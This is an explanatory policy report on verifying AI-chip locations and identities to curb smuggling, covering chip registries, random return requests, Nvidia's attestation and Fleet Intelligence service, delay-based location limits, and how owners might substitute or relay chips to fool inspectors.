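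A thief can also use a stolen chip sooner than stolen nuclear material, because a GPU works as soon as somebody plugs it in. The IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium in spent fuel into bomb parts takes one to three months, and that low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve. It has used such estimates to decide how quickly it must detect a theft. However, one GPU can't do much, and a long training run on thousands of them would still give inspectors some time to detect the theft.

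Chips have a large advantage over nuclear fuel because each can carry its own secret key. A fuel assembly's serial number is on the structure that holds the uranium, not on the uranium itself, while a chip's key can be inside the die that does the computing. Keys could also make simultaneous inspection easier. Instead of sending people to 50 data centres on the same morning, a verifier could ask every chip in all of them for a signed answer within the same few minutes. A borrowed GPU would answer with a key that the registry lists at another site. This works only if owners cannot copy keys or relay answers, and if the registry correctly records where each chip belongs.

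### What Baker draws from arms control

Baker thinks that arms control gives grounds for qualified optimism about AI treaties. For each of three kinds of nuclear agreement (those covering the spread of weapons, US and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests), the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. These systems also caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. A successful fraud would be missing from this record, but the record does show that rival states have accepted intrusive inspections for decades and found them useful.

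Baker considers rules on training large AI models, with inspectors verifying compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and the lack of any precedent. Baker argues that preparation could reduce each of them to a level that states managed in the nuclear case. For example, nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power plants are, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be tolerable. By a rough calculation, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, if the rules covered only large-scale work in data centres. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than a third of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

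The argument depends on two preparations. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways for an inspector with access to a chip to check it without exposing the owner's data. The nuclear precedent helps least here, because chips have no equivalent of the blue glow. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers that they could extend quickly once there was political will. Avellar and Grunewald argue similarly that export controls are a chance to try out methods that a later agreement on AI could use.

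A first system for inspecting AI hardware would probably miss some violations. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the failure in Iraq persuaded governments to give the IAEA more access.

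## Choosing chips at random from a registry

When an inspector visits a site, she examines hardware that the owner has had time to arrange. In a *random return request*, the government instead picks a chip from its own records and orders the owner to send it in within a day or two.

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed inspecting chips chosen at random from a registry. CNAS recommended the idea directly to BIS in its *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024). Avellar and Grunewald have since worked out more detail. They rate it as highly as on-site visits for effectiveness, though nobody uses it for export controls yet.

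### From the draw to the return

In the 2023 version, BIS picks a random set of chip identifiers from the registry every two weeks and notifies the owners. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving each owner 24 to 48 hours to get the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or office of the Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm. The owner has to use an established courier, so that the receipt shows where the parcel came from.

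Staff at the office compare the chip's identifiers with the records, look for signs of tampering and send the chip back. CNAS expects this to take under ten minutes per chip with a high-resolution camera and a plug-in scanner that reads the identifier. The owner gets the chip back within a day or two of its arrival at the office. If a chip arrives late, shows damage or never comes, BIS can investigate the owner and any previous owners, visit the site, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more chips.

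Having the chip at her own desk helps the inspector a good deal, because she can test it offline on her own equipment, which rules out an answer relayed from elsewhere. Nobody is there to distract her or explain away a failure to start.

Return requests also work for chips in storage. The main remote alternative is a delay-based location check, in which a chip sends a signed reply to a nearby server and the response time shows the farthest away the chip could be. That works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would have been useless for Company-1's servers, which were supposedly in warehouses. But Super Micro had records of what it had sold, and somebody could have picked ten servers from them and asked for a GPU from each. Company-1 could not have taken a working GPU out of a replica.

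### What the registry has to record

The registry must identify each chip and name its owner. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* proposes a very similar scheme, in which sellers register each sale using an identifier the manufacturer gave the chip. Because repairers can move a chip package to another board, the entry should link the board's number to a number stored in the chip.

The entry also needs an address and the name of whoever physically has the chip. Many companies keep their chips in somebody else's data centre, and CNAS proposes making the owner responsible for getting the chip from the host. Without an address, BIS could not tell whether a parcel had come from the right place.

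Registry records go out of date. The proposals would require reports when chips are resold, destroyed or lost, and a working registry would also need reports of moves and repairs. The table shows who could report each event and how an owner might exploit a lax rule.

| Event | Who should report it | What changes in the registry | How an owner could exploit a lax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | Chip maker or server builder | New entry with identifiers, buyer and address | Buy chips that nobody registers |
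| Resale | Seller, with the buyer's confirmation | Owner, holder and address | Name a shell company as the buyer |
| Move to another site | Owner | Holder and address | Report the move only after a request arrives |
| Repair | Repairer or chip maker | New board number, linked to the same chip | Explain a mismatched number as a repair |
| Scrapping or loss | Owner, with proof from a recycler or insurer | Entry closed, with the evidence attached | Write off chips that went to China |

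Resale is the hardest of these to track because sellers have little reason to report it. One remedy would copy car registration, where a seller who doesn't report the sale keeps getting the new driver's parking fines. The registered owner of a chip would stay responsible for presenting it for inspection until a new owner accepted it in the registry.

The registry should also require proof that a chip has been scrapped. Otherwise, an owner could remove a missing chip from the registry by reporting it as scrapped, and would not need a dummy to pass inspection. A sudden rise in reported dead chips well above a site's normal failure rate would also warrant an inspection.

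If 1% of registry entries are wrong because people forgot to report repairs and disposals, an honest owner will fail to produce about one requested chip in a hundred, as will an owner who has smuggled 1% of the stock. BIS would have to follow up each failure before drawing any conclusion, and if many were innocent, its staff might stop taking failures seriously.

A registry could build on existing reporting requirements. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, but data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips must already keep such logs and report twice a year. Exporters of certain high-performance computers must also report after shipment, and CNAS proposes modelling the new reporting duty on that requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would allow but not require a federal record of this kind.

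### A rack traced from Shanghai to Malaysia

In November 2026, journalists traced a rack of restricted chips without a registry of this sort. The rack was a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nobody may ship these to China without a US licence. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The lender's filings to Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times.

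Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the Taiwanese company Gigabyte as the builder (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Three days after the report, a spokesperson said the company had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). He did not name the customer, and Gigabyte did not know how the equipment had got to Shanghai. The company added that the shipment to Malaysia had an export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026).

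With one serial number, Gigabyte could connect a particular machine to a particular sale. Days earlier, Reuters had found up to $270 million of AI servers and modules, much of it at the same data centre, in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment pledged for loans. Those records did not show whether the servers held restricted chips or how they had entered the country, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026).

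The server could not be traced past its first customer because nobody outside the trade had a record of what happened next. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) observes that serial numbers often help only after the fact, and that a customer's written promise not to divert a server is just paperwork. In this case, the serial number became known about a year after the sale, and only because the holder wanted a loan.

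The number was also probably genuine because of the loan. A lender wants to know exactly which rack it can seize, so the borrower had a reason to give the right number. An owner hiding a missing chip from an inspector has the opposite incentive. The tracing is good evidence that records can link a unit to its buyer, but it doesn't show that serial numbers would be reliable if an owner tried to deceive an inspector.

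A registry would have given BIS the customer's name immediately. The chance that a random request would have exposed the diversion depends on how many chips BIS asks for. CNAS suggests calling in about one chip in 2,000 each year. At that rate, the chance of drawing at least one of the rack's 72 chips in a year is under 4%.

### Why the draw must come from the registry

Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips at one site, but 100 of them are secretly in China. An inspector who picks 295 chips from the racks can't pick any of the missing ones. Even if she tests all 9,900 chips in the building, every one will pass. She might notice that the total is 100 short, unless the owner has filled the gaps with dummies.

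If an inspector chooses chips from a list the owner supplies, the owner can leave missing chips off it. If she draws at random from a registry the owner can't edit, a missing chip is as likely to be selected as any other, and the owner then has to produce it or explain its absence. She also has to keep the selection secret until she sends the request, because an owner who knew in advance which chips would be selected could bring them back in time.

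A random draw from the registry can't select unrecorded chips, so the inspector should also pick some chips she can see on the floor and look them up in the registry. Auditors commonly check a company's stock in both directions for the same reason.

### How many chips to ask for

Let *N* be the number of chips in the registry, *d* the number missing and *n* the number the inspector requests. Any one missing chip has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the draw, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *d* escape is roughly that figure multiplied by itself *d* times. The inspector therefore catches at least one with probability of about

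1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

If 100 of 10,000 registered chips are missing and an inspector requests 295 at random, each missing chip has a 97.05% chance of not being selected, but the chance that none of the 100 is selected is only about 5%. Requesting about 3% of the chips therefore gives the inspector about a 95% chance of detection.

CNAS uses a slightly different approximation, which gives 298. In either formula, the number of requests needed depends mostly on the share of chips that are missing. Detecting that 1% of a million chips are missing takes about as many requests as detecting that 1% of 10,000 are. This makes random sampling attractive for a large stock, because BIS can look for large-scale smuggling with a few hundred parcels.

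The goal in the 2023 paper is to detect, with 90% confidence, the loss of 10,000 chips from a worldwide stock of one million, which takes 229 requests. To have the same confidence within any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 requests a year, which the paper rounds to one chip in 2,000. If ten million chips were in circulation and 10,000 were missing, it would need about ten times as many requests.

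CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, so losing 10,000 chips no longer looks like an extreme case. Larger losses are easier to detect, because BIS needs only about a tenth as many requests if ten times as many chips are missing.

The worldwide scheme would be much less effective against a single dishonest owner. If BIS called in one chip in 2,000 each year, the owner of 10,000 chips would get about five requests a year. If 100 of those chips were missing, the chance that a year's requests would include at least one of them would be about 5%. To raise that chance to 95% for every such owner, BIS would have to call in nearly 3% of all chips each year, or 29,500 per million.

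BIS could make fewer of these requests by concentrating on risky buyers. CNAS suggests asking trusted firms less often and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. Both ideas are sensible, but they would give smugglers a reason to pose as trusted firms or buy eight chips at a time. A low rate of requests for everyone would be safer than a full exemption.

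### When the owner can send a substitute

The calculation so far assumes that the owner of a missing chip has nothing to send in its place. Avellar and Grunewald expect some owners to send a replica or a relabelled chip, and they want embassy staff to be able to spot both.

Suppose the owner answers each request for a missing chip with a substitute that passes inspection 90% of the time. A missing chip now exposes the owner only if the inspector requests it and spots the substitute, so *n*/*N* in the formula falls to a tenth of its value. The same 295 requests now have only a 26% chance of catching the owner. To get back to 95%, the inspector would have to request about 2,950 chips, nearly a third of those at the site.

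| Share of substitutes that pass | Chance of detection with 295 requests | Requests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 295 |
| 50% | 77% | 590 |
| 90% | 26% | 2,950 |
| 99% | 3% | Out of reach: checking all 10,000 gives 63% |

The table treats each substitute's chance of detection as independent of the others. In practice, a method that gets past the staff once will probably do so again, so an owner who has found a good one may face a lower risk of detection than the table shows.

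As with spares for a site visit, the owner needs substitutes only for the missing chips that are drawn. A draw of 295 will include about three of the 100 missing chips on average, and six substitutes would be enough in about 97% of draws. If the inspector examines only the label, the owner doesn't have to buy spares, because any of the roughly 9,600 real chips that the inspector hasn't requested can carry a missing chip's label for a week.

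An inspector would do better to improve the examination than to send for more chips. Catching half of the substitutes instead of a tenth helps as much as making the sample five times larger. The plug-in scanner is a good start because it lets staff compare the number on the sticker with the one stored inside the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then switching the chip on to verify its identity with its secret key.

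Photographs could also help. If staff keep a close-up of every chip they examine, an owner who reuses the same few stand-ins risks sending one that staff have already seen under another number.

### Cost and disruption

CNAS estimates that a full programme would have fixed costs of about $10.8 million a year, mostly for three staff at headquarters and one at each of 30 Commercial Service offices. Each inspection would add about $200, bringing the total to $10.9 million for 500 inspections a year and nearly $17 million for 30,000, the programme's full capacity. Even the higher figure is less than 4% of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in 2027.

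CNAS assumes that each of the 30 offices could handle up to 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, but an office in Malaysia would probably get far more parcels than one in Portugal. Each parcel could contain a GPU worth $45,000 or more, so the offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a real chip. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that this is a substantial burden and suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

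They don't expect much disruption for owners, because data centres already replace failed chips. That is reasonable at one request per 2,000 chips a year, which is about a ninth of the replacement rate in the study they cite. At 295 requests per 10,000 chips, requests would outnumber those replacements by more than six to one. At 2,950, the owner would have to remove almost 30% of the chips each year.

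Newer hardware is harder to ship. The 2023 estimate of $50 to ship a GPU assumes that someone can remove it and box it. The rack in Shanghai weighs more than 1,500 kg, and each tray holds several GPUs along with ordinary processors and liquid cooling. The owner would probably have to send a whole tray, and the examiner would need a way to power and cool it. For racks like this, it may be easier to keep the random draw but have the inspector travel to the selected chips.

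### Borders and deadlines

A registry run by the United States would be weakest where chips change hands abroad. Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. US export law still applies to a chip after a foreign company resells it, and BIS can fine foreign sellers. But Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would help BIS record these sales.

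If the registered owner is a shell company that has since vanished, nobody will answer the request. BIS would then know that something was wrong and could look at who sold to the company and what else that seller had shipped, but it would not get the chip back. The scheme is useful mostly for deterring the next sale, which depends on BIS acting quickly, because a smuggler who expects a letter two years later has little to fear.

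The short deadline is meant to prove that the chip was already in the right country. CNAS assumes that nobody could send a chip from China or Russia in time without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. This seems right for freight, which has to clear customs, but less so for a single GPU in somebody's luggage, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours. The courier's receipt shows where the parcel was sent from, but the chip might have arrived there that morning.

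Bringing chips back would still be awkward, because the smuggler has presumably sold them to someone who is using them. But a draw of 295 would include only about three missing chips, so the smuggler would have few to return. A shorter deadline would make this harder, but it would also cause more innocent owners to fail. BIS could also request a signed location reply from an installed chip as soon as it sends the request, and then have the owner mail the chip in. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the related recommendation of combining a registry with delay-based checks, so that regulators could verify more reliably that chips are not in restricted places.

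### The replacement chip

In both versions of the scheme, BIS would keep a reserve of controlled chips and lend one to the owner while the requested chip is away, so that the owner does not lose the use of a GPU. CNAS budgets for 100 of these chips at $40,000 each, or $800,000 a year if BIS replaces them every five years.

If BIS lends a genuine, working replacement before the owner has sent in the requested chip, an owner whose chip is missing could send the replacement back under the missing chip's number. A careful BIS would keep a record of the identifiers stored in its reserve chips, so that the scanner would flag one immediately, and would lend nothing until the requested chip had arrived and passed.

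By then the loan would save the owner only a day or two of downtime. Large data centres keep their own spares for repairs, so they could do without it. The loan would matter more to a small customer with eight or sixteen GPUs and no spares.

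## Nvidia's chip keys and its Fleet Intelligence tool

Mailing a chip to an embassy takes it out of service for days. Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs can also identify themselves electronically without leaving the rack, so an inspector could check every running chip at a site. Nvidia has built this ability into a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service.

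### How a GPU proves which GPU it is

The check depends on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The GPU's private key goes into the die at manufacture and is supposed to stay there. The matching public key doesn't need to be secret. The GPU can use its private key to compute a *signature*, a number attached to a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the private key.

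Owners don't have to wait for new hardware, because the necessary key is already in the processors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, who points to Nvidia documentation showing this.

An inspector also needs evidence that a public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. This evidence is a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular device. In a *certificate chain*, Nvidia uses a master key to certify a few intermediate keys, then uses those to certify the keys in individual chips. The inspector's computer can follow the chain from any chip back to the master key, and needs only the public half of that key.

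The full check has five steps:

1. The inspector's computer sends the GPU a *challenge*, which is a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The GPU collects *measurements* of its firmware. These are short codes computed from the firmware, and changing even one bit of the firmware gives a different code.
3. The GPU signs the challenge and the measurements together and returns them with its certificates.
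4. The inspector's computer checks the signature, follows the certificates back to Nvidia and confirms that the reply contains the number it just sent.
5. It compares the measurements with the correct values for that firmware, and the chip's identity with the registry.

Without the random number, an owner could record a chip's reply, tamper with the chip and play back the recording whenever an inspector asked.

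Nvidia's own servers do most of the checking in Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's introduction to the tool, software on the customer's machine obtains signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's startup firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

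The daily checks help catch an owner who restores a chip's firmware just before an inspection. If the records go back six months, the owner has to explain any day when the chip failed a check or did not report. The measurements cover only firmware and settings, so an inspector who suspects physical tampering still needs the X-ray machine.

A pass means only that a genuine GPU is running firmware that Nvidia recognises, so a spare would pass too. To catch a spare, somebody has to complete the fifth step by comparing the chip's identity with a registry. The registry has to list the chip's public key or a number tied to it, not just a board serial number.

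*NVIDIA Attestation*, a summary of the company's documentation, also lists an OCSP service, a standard way to check whether a certificate's issuer has withdrawn it. If an owner reported a chip as scrapped, Nvidia could withdraw the chip's certificate, and nobody could then present the chip as a spare.

### What the service collects

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent gathers data on the server, its GPUs and the network, including power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each GPU is. It sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows the customer its fleet on a dashboard. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service combines such readings with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is.

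The signature makes the firmware measurements hard to fake, but the agent runs on a computer that the owner controls, so an inspector should treat an unsigned temperature reading as an unverified claim by the owner. The dashboard also groups machines into zones by location, but the zones appear to reflect where the customer enrolled the machines, which is also an unverified claim.

The customer can download reports of the fleet and its integrity checks, but could edit them before giving them to BIS. It would be safer for BIS to get the results directly from Nvidia or to ask for the signed replies.

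Fleet Intelligence can monitor three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers attestation only for the newer two. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so of the models named in the Super Micro indictment, only the B200 would get this signed check. The limit seems to come from Fleet Intelligence rather than the chips, because Intel's documentation for its attestation service lists the H100 as supported.

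When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, installing it was optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. In the November announcement, Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and says it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

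That is about 12,500 eight-GPU servers, six times as many as Super Micro's auditors recorded in August 2025. It is also less than the upper end of CNAS's estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The GPUs Fleet Intelligence covers so far probably belong mostly to owners with little to hide, since smugglers are unlikely to have volunteered.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gives no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing. The rule also covers only neoclouds, and a company like Company-1, which allegedly ordered its servers as if for its own use, might not count as one.

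### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

GPS works poorly for locating AI chips because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. According to IAPS, delay-based checks are less precise than GPS but harder to fool.

A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

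maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's signed reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. It could be in Singapore but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,750 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds. Without the signature, another computer near Kuala Lumpur could have sent the reply. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant in which a chip's security processor makes authenticated measurements of this kind at startup, which would be enough to tell North America from north-east Asia.

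Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. The operator can narrow the area by timing replies to several servers and allowing for typical network speeds. But if the owner has an unusually fast line, the chip will look closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn of this, and of owners who slow the replies down to hide where a chip is. They suggest registering each chip at a specific address and placing many servers near high-risk countries.

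A regulator who only wants to rule out China can avoid the first problem by using the physical limit instead of typical speeds. A safe limit is 150 km per millisecond, because radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre. At 5 milliseconds, the chip would be within 750 km, which still excludes Shanghai.

It isn't clear which approach Nvidia takes. In *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a company official compares the result to what other internet-based services can provide, which sounds more like an estimate than a strict limit.

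Published accuracy figures vary. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median error at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News gives a best-case figure of about 20 miles, which it took from a Tech Times article citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

A circle with a radius of 20 miles (32 km) around the centre of Singapore covers the whole island and also Johor Bahru, in Malaysia. In *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, Stanciuc (2026) says the tool shows where each GPU sits, but that overstates its precision if the location comes from signal delay.

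If a site has two halls 200 metres apart, moving a chip from one to the other changes the round-trip time by two millionths of a second. Ordinary variation in network traffic would be much larger than that, and an error of 32 km is 160 times the distance between the halls. So the check can help establish that a chip is in Malaysia, but an inspector standing in hall A can't use it to determine whether the chip that replied is in front of her or in hall B.

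### Which substitutions would get through

A dummy has no private key, so it can't produce a signature. But a remote check works only on machines that are switched on, online and running the agent. A dummy in a warehouse would be missing from the dashboard, but so would a real server still in its box or on a ship.

A missing report is useful if somebody knows which chips should be reporting. If Super Micro had required every GPU to report within 90 days of delivery, a customer with thousands that failed to report would have stood out before anyone visited the warehouse. Some chips would not report for innocent reasons, such as an unfinished building or a secure network with no internet connection, so an inspector would treat a missing report as a reason to visit rather than as proof of wrongdoing.

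A spare chip has a different key from the chip it replaces. The three spares that would have been enough for about 98% of visits in the earlier example would therefore fail here, as long as the inspector checks each chip's identity and not just whether it passes.

A borrowed unit also replies under its own identity, so the registry will reveal a move from a site 10 km away even though signal delay won't. Querying both sites at once will also reveal the borrowing, because the borrowed chip can supply only one of the keys the two sites should have.

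Relaying is harder to detect. The owner puts a dummy in the rack and passes the inspector's challenge to the real chip elsewhere, which signs it. Neither the random number nor the signature exposes the swap, because the reply is fresh and comes from the chip the inspector asked for.

Signal delay reveals this if the real chip is far away. A chip in Shanghai can't reply to Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, even if a dummy in Kuala Lumpur passes on the message. But the delay looks normal if the real chip is in the next hall, perhaps because the owner has tampered with it and doesn't want anybody to open it.

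A copied key would be worse, since a device holding the copy could reply from the right place while the real chip worked in China and never went online. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from server hardware, so an inspector can't treat a valid signature as conclusive. For this reason, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by hardware fingerprints instead of keys.

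| What the owner presents | Nvidia's pass or fail | Identity compared with a registry | Signal delay from a distant server | Test of a disconnected unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | No reply | No reply | No reply | No reply |
| Working spare | Passes | Wrong identity | Passes | Wrong identity |
| Unit borrowed from a nearby site | Passes | Listed at the other site | Passes | Listed at the other site |
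| Dummy relaying a chip in the next hall | Passes | Passes | Passes | No reply |
| Dummy relaying a chip in another region | Passes | Passes | Reply too slow | No reply |
| Device with a copied key | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, but may fail a heavy computation |

### Testing a unit chosen on the spot

To defeat a nearby relay, the inspector has to tie the reply to the hardware in front of her. Avellar and Grunewald don't say how to carry out their identity check of a powered-on chip, but it could work as follows.

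Before the visit, the inspector gets the list of chip identities registered at the site. She loads a laptop with Nvidia's public master key, the reference values for current firmware and a recent list of withdrawn certificates. She can then check the chips' replies offline, without contacting Nvidia.

At the site, the inspector uses a random number she generated herself to pick a server by its position, such as rack 14, third from the top. She doesn't tell the staff her choice in advance, and she stays with the server from then on. The staff move any running jobs elsewhere and unplug the server from the network, leaving only its power cable and a link to her laptop.

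The laptop sends a different random challenge to each of the eight GPUs. It should get back eight valid signatures from eight different chips, all registered at this site. The server's software relays the messages, but the inspector doesn't have to trust that software, because it can withhold or forward a reply but can't forge one. She then compares the chips' identities with the board numbers and labels, and seals the case so that nobody has to repeat the work next time.

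These checks need no special equipment. io.net, a company that rents out GPUs, publishes a *GPU Attestation and Verification Guide* that shows customers how to run Nvidia's attestation tools on a rented machine. An inspector could rent some of a cloud provider's GPUs without saying who she was and check their identities. She would learn that the provider has access to those chips, but not which building they are in.

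An owner could hide a radio in a dummy so that the dummy could still reach the real chip after the cables were disconnected. Cutting the power would not expose this, because the radio would stop too. Timing the responses wouldn't either if the real chip were only 200 metres away. A better test is to have the GPUs run a heavy computation on a large file of random data from the inspector's drive. A radio link that carried one gigabyte a second would need 100 seconds to send a 100-gigabyte file, while a GPU in the same server might receive it in 15. The test would also be hard to pass with a small device that held a copied key and could do little else.

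Disconnecting servers costs the owner money, so the inspector would disconnect only a sample. At the site with 1,000 chips, she could first query all of them over the network, which rules out spares and plain dummies. Suppose the owner has moved 50 tampered chips to another hall and is relaying their replies through dummy servers. With eight chips to a server, at least seven of the 125 servers in the inspected hall must be wholly or partly fake. If the inspector disconnects 20 servers at random, she has about a 71% chance of choosing at least one of the seven.

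A random sample of 20 chips gave her similar odds at the start, but only if the owner showed her the chips she asked for. Here the owner can't swap in something better, because a spare would fail the identity check and a dummy would lose its connection.

For servers in storage, she can run the same test after moving a few of them, under seal, to a data centre.

### The case for using it

Remote checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers that time chips' replies. The running cost matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. CNAS's return programme would cost $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections. For roughly the same money, the servers could query every connected chip every day.

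Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100 chips used Google's existing cloud service, so the servers may not have to be new. Nvidia has acknowledged that it could build a system to transmit limited data on location and configuration, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Representative Bill Foster, who backs a legal mandate for such checks, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence still makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is unworkable.

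CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, rates delay-based checks as more robust than inventory software, video inspections or mailing in chips, and recommends physical inspections to follow up leads from those checks. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald disagree about mailing in chips, rating return requests as highly as delay-based checks. The substitution problem favours keeping both methods, since an owner can relay an electronic answer but must produce a physical chip for a return request.

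Some honest sellers may want the tool too. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a branch in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US licensing rules another hurdle for customers who had already passed screening, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get those customers' purchases approved.

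### Surveillance, and relying on the seller

The privacy objection is stronger for some parts of the system than for others. To check for substitution, an inspector needs a signed identity, the firmware measurements and perhaps the measured delay, none of which expose the data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence also collects power use and how busy each GPU is, and a long record of this could reveal when a company started a large training run. An export regulator doesn't need that information, and a foreign government might well object to an American company having it.

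Most of Nvidia's replies date from when the service was optional. In December 2025 Nvidia stressed that customers install the agent themselves, that it can read data but not change how a GPU works, and that anyone would be able to inspect its code. It also said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Wccftech carried a similar assurance that no feature lets Nvidia or anyone else disable a GPU remotely.

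The agent's open code addresses worries about what data leaves a customer's site well, because the customer can check what the agent sends. It doesn't show what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. The argument that customers can opt out no longer applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia's denial that its chips have kill switches addresses a different fear, since a chip can sign a challenge without anybody being able to turn it off.

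Transformer also describes a commercial risk. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and if other governments come to distrust chips that report to an American company, they may turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Huawei's chips are currently well behind in quality and supply, so this is mainly a risk for later years.

Critics also doubt that location is the right thing to measure. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is correct. Even if attestation shows that the right chip is in roughly the right place, a customer in Shanghai can rent it over the internet.

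The more serious difficulty for an inspector is that Nvidia sells the chips, certifies their keys, sets the reference values and runs the service that determines whether they pass. A seller may not look hard for reasons to stop supplying a large buyer. Super Micro also checked its own customer in an August 2025 audit, and prosecutors allege that an insider steered that audit.

To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time and record the replies. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. Nvidia would still have to certify the keys, because only the manufacturer can vouch for which key went into which chip. But it could give the third party a list of all the keys it has certified, so that someone other than the seller could ask about chips that never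 reply.

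## Recognising a GPU by its manufacturing differences

Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by small differences in how its hardware behaves, because an owner might extract the GPU's private key. The differences arise by accident during manufacture, so there is no stored secret to extract.

### Why two chips of one design differ

Factories make chips to within a tolerance, and no two are exactly alike. The variation affects how fast each die can run and how much current it leaks, so performance differs from chip to chip, as *ClusterBench* (2026) explains.

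These differences can be large. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centres for *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*. The GPUs within each cluster were the same model, but their performance varied by 8% on average and up to 22%. Cooling and power limits explain some of this. But slow GPUs tend to stay slow, according to *PAL* (2024), and temperature does not account for all the variation.

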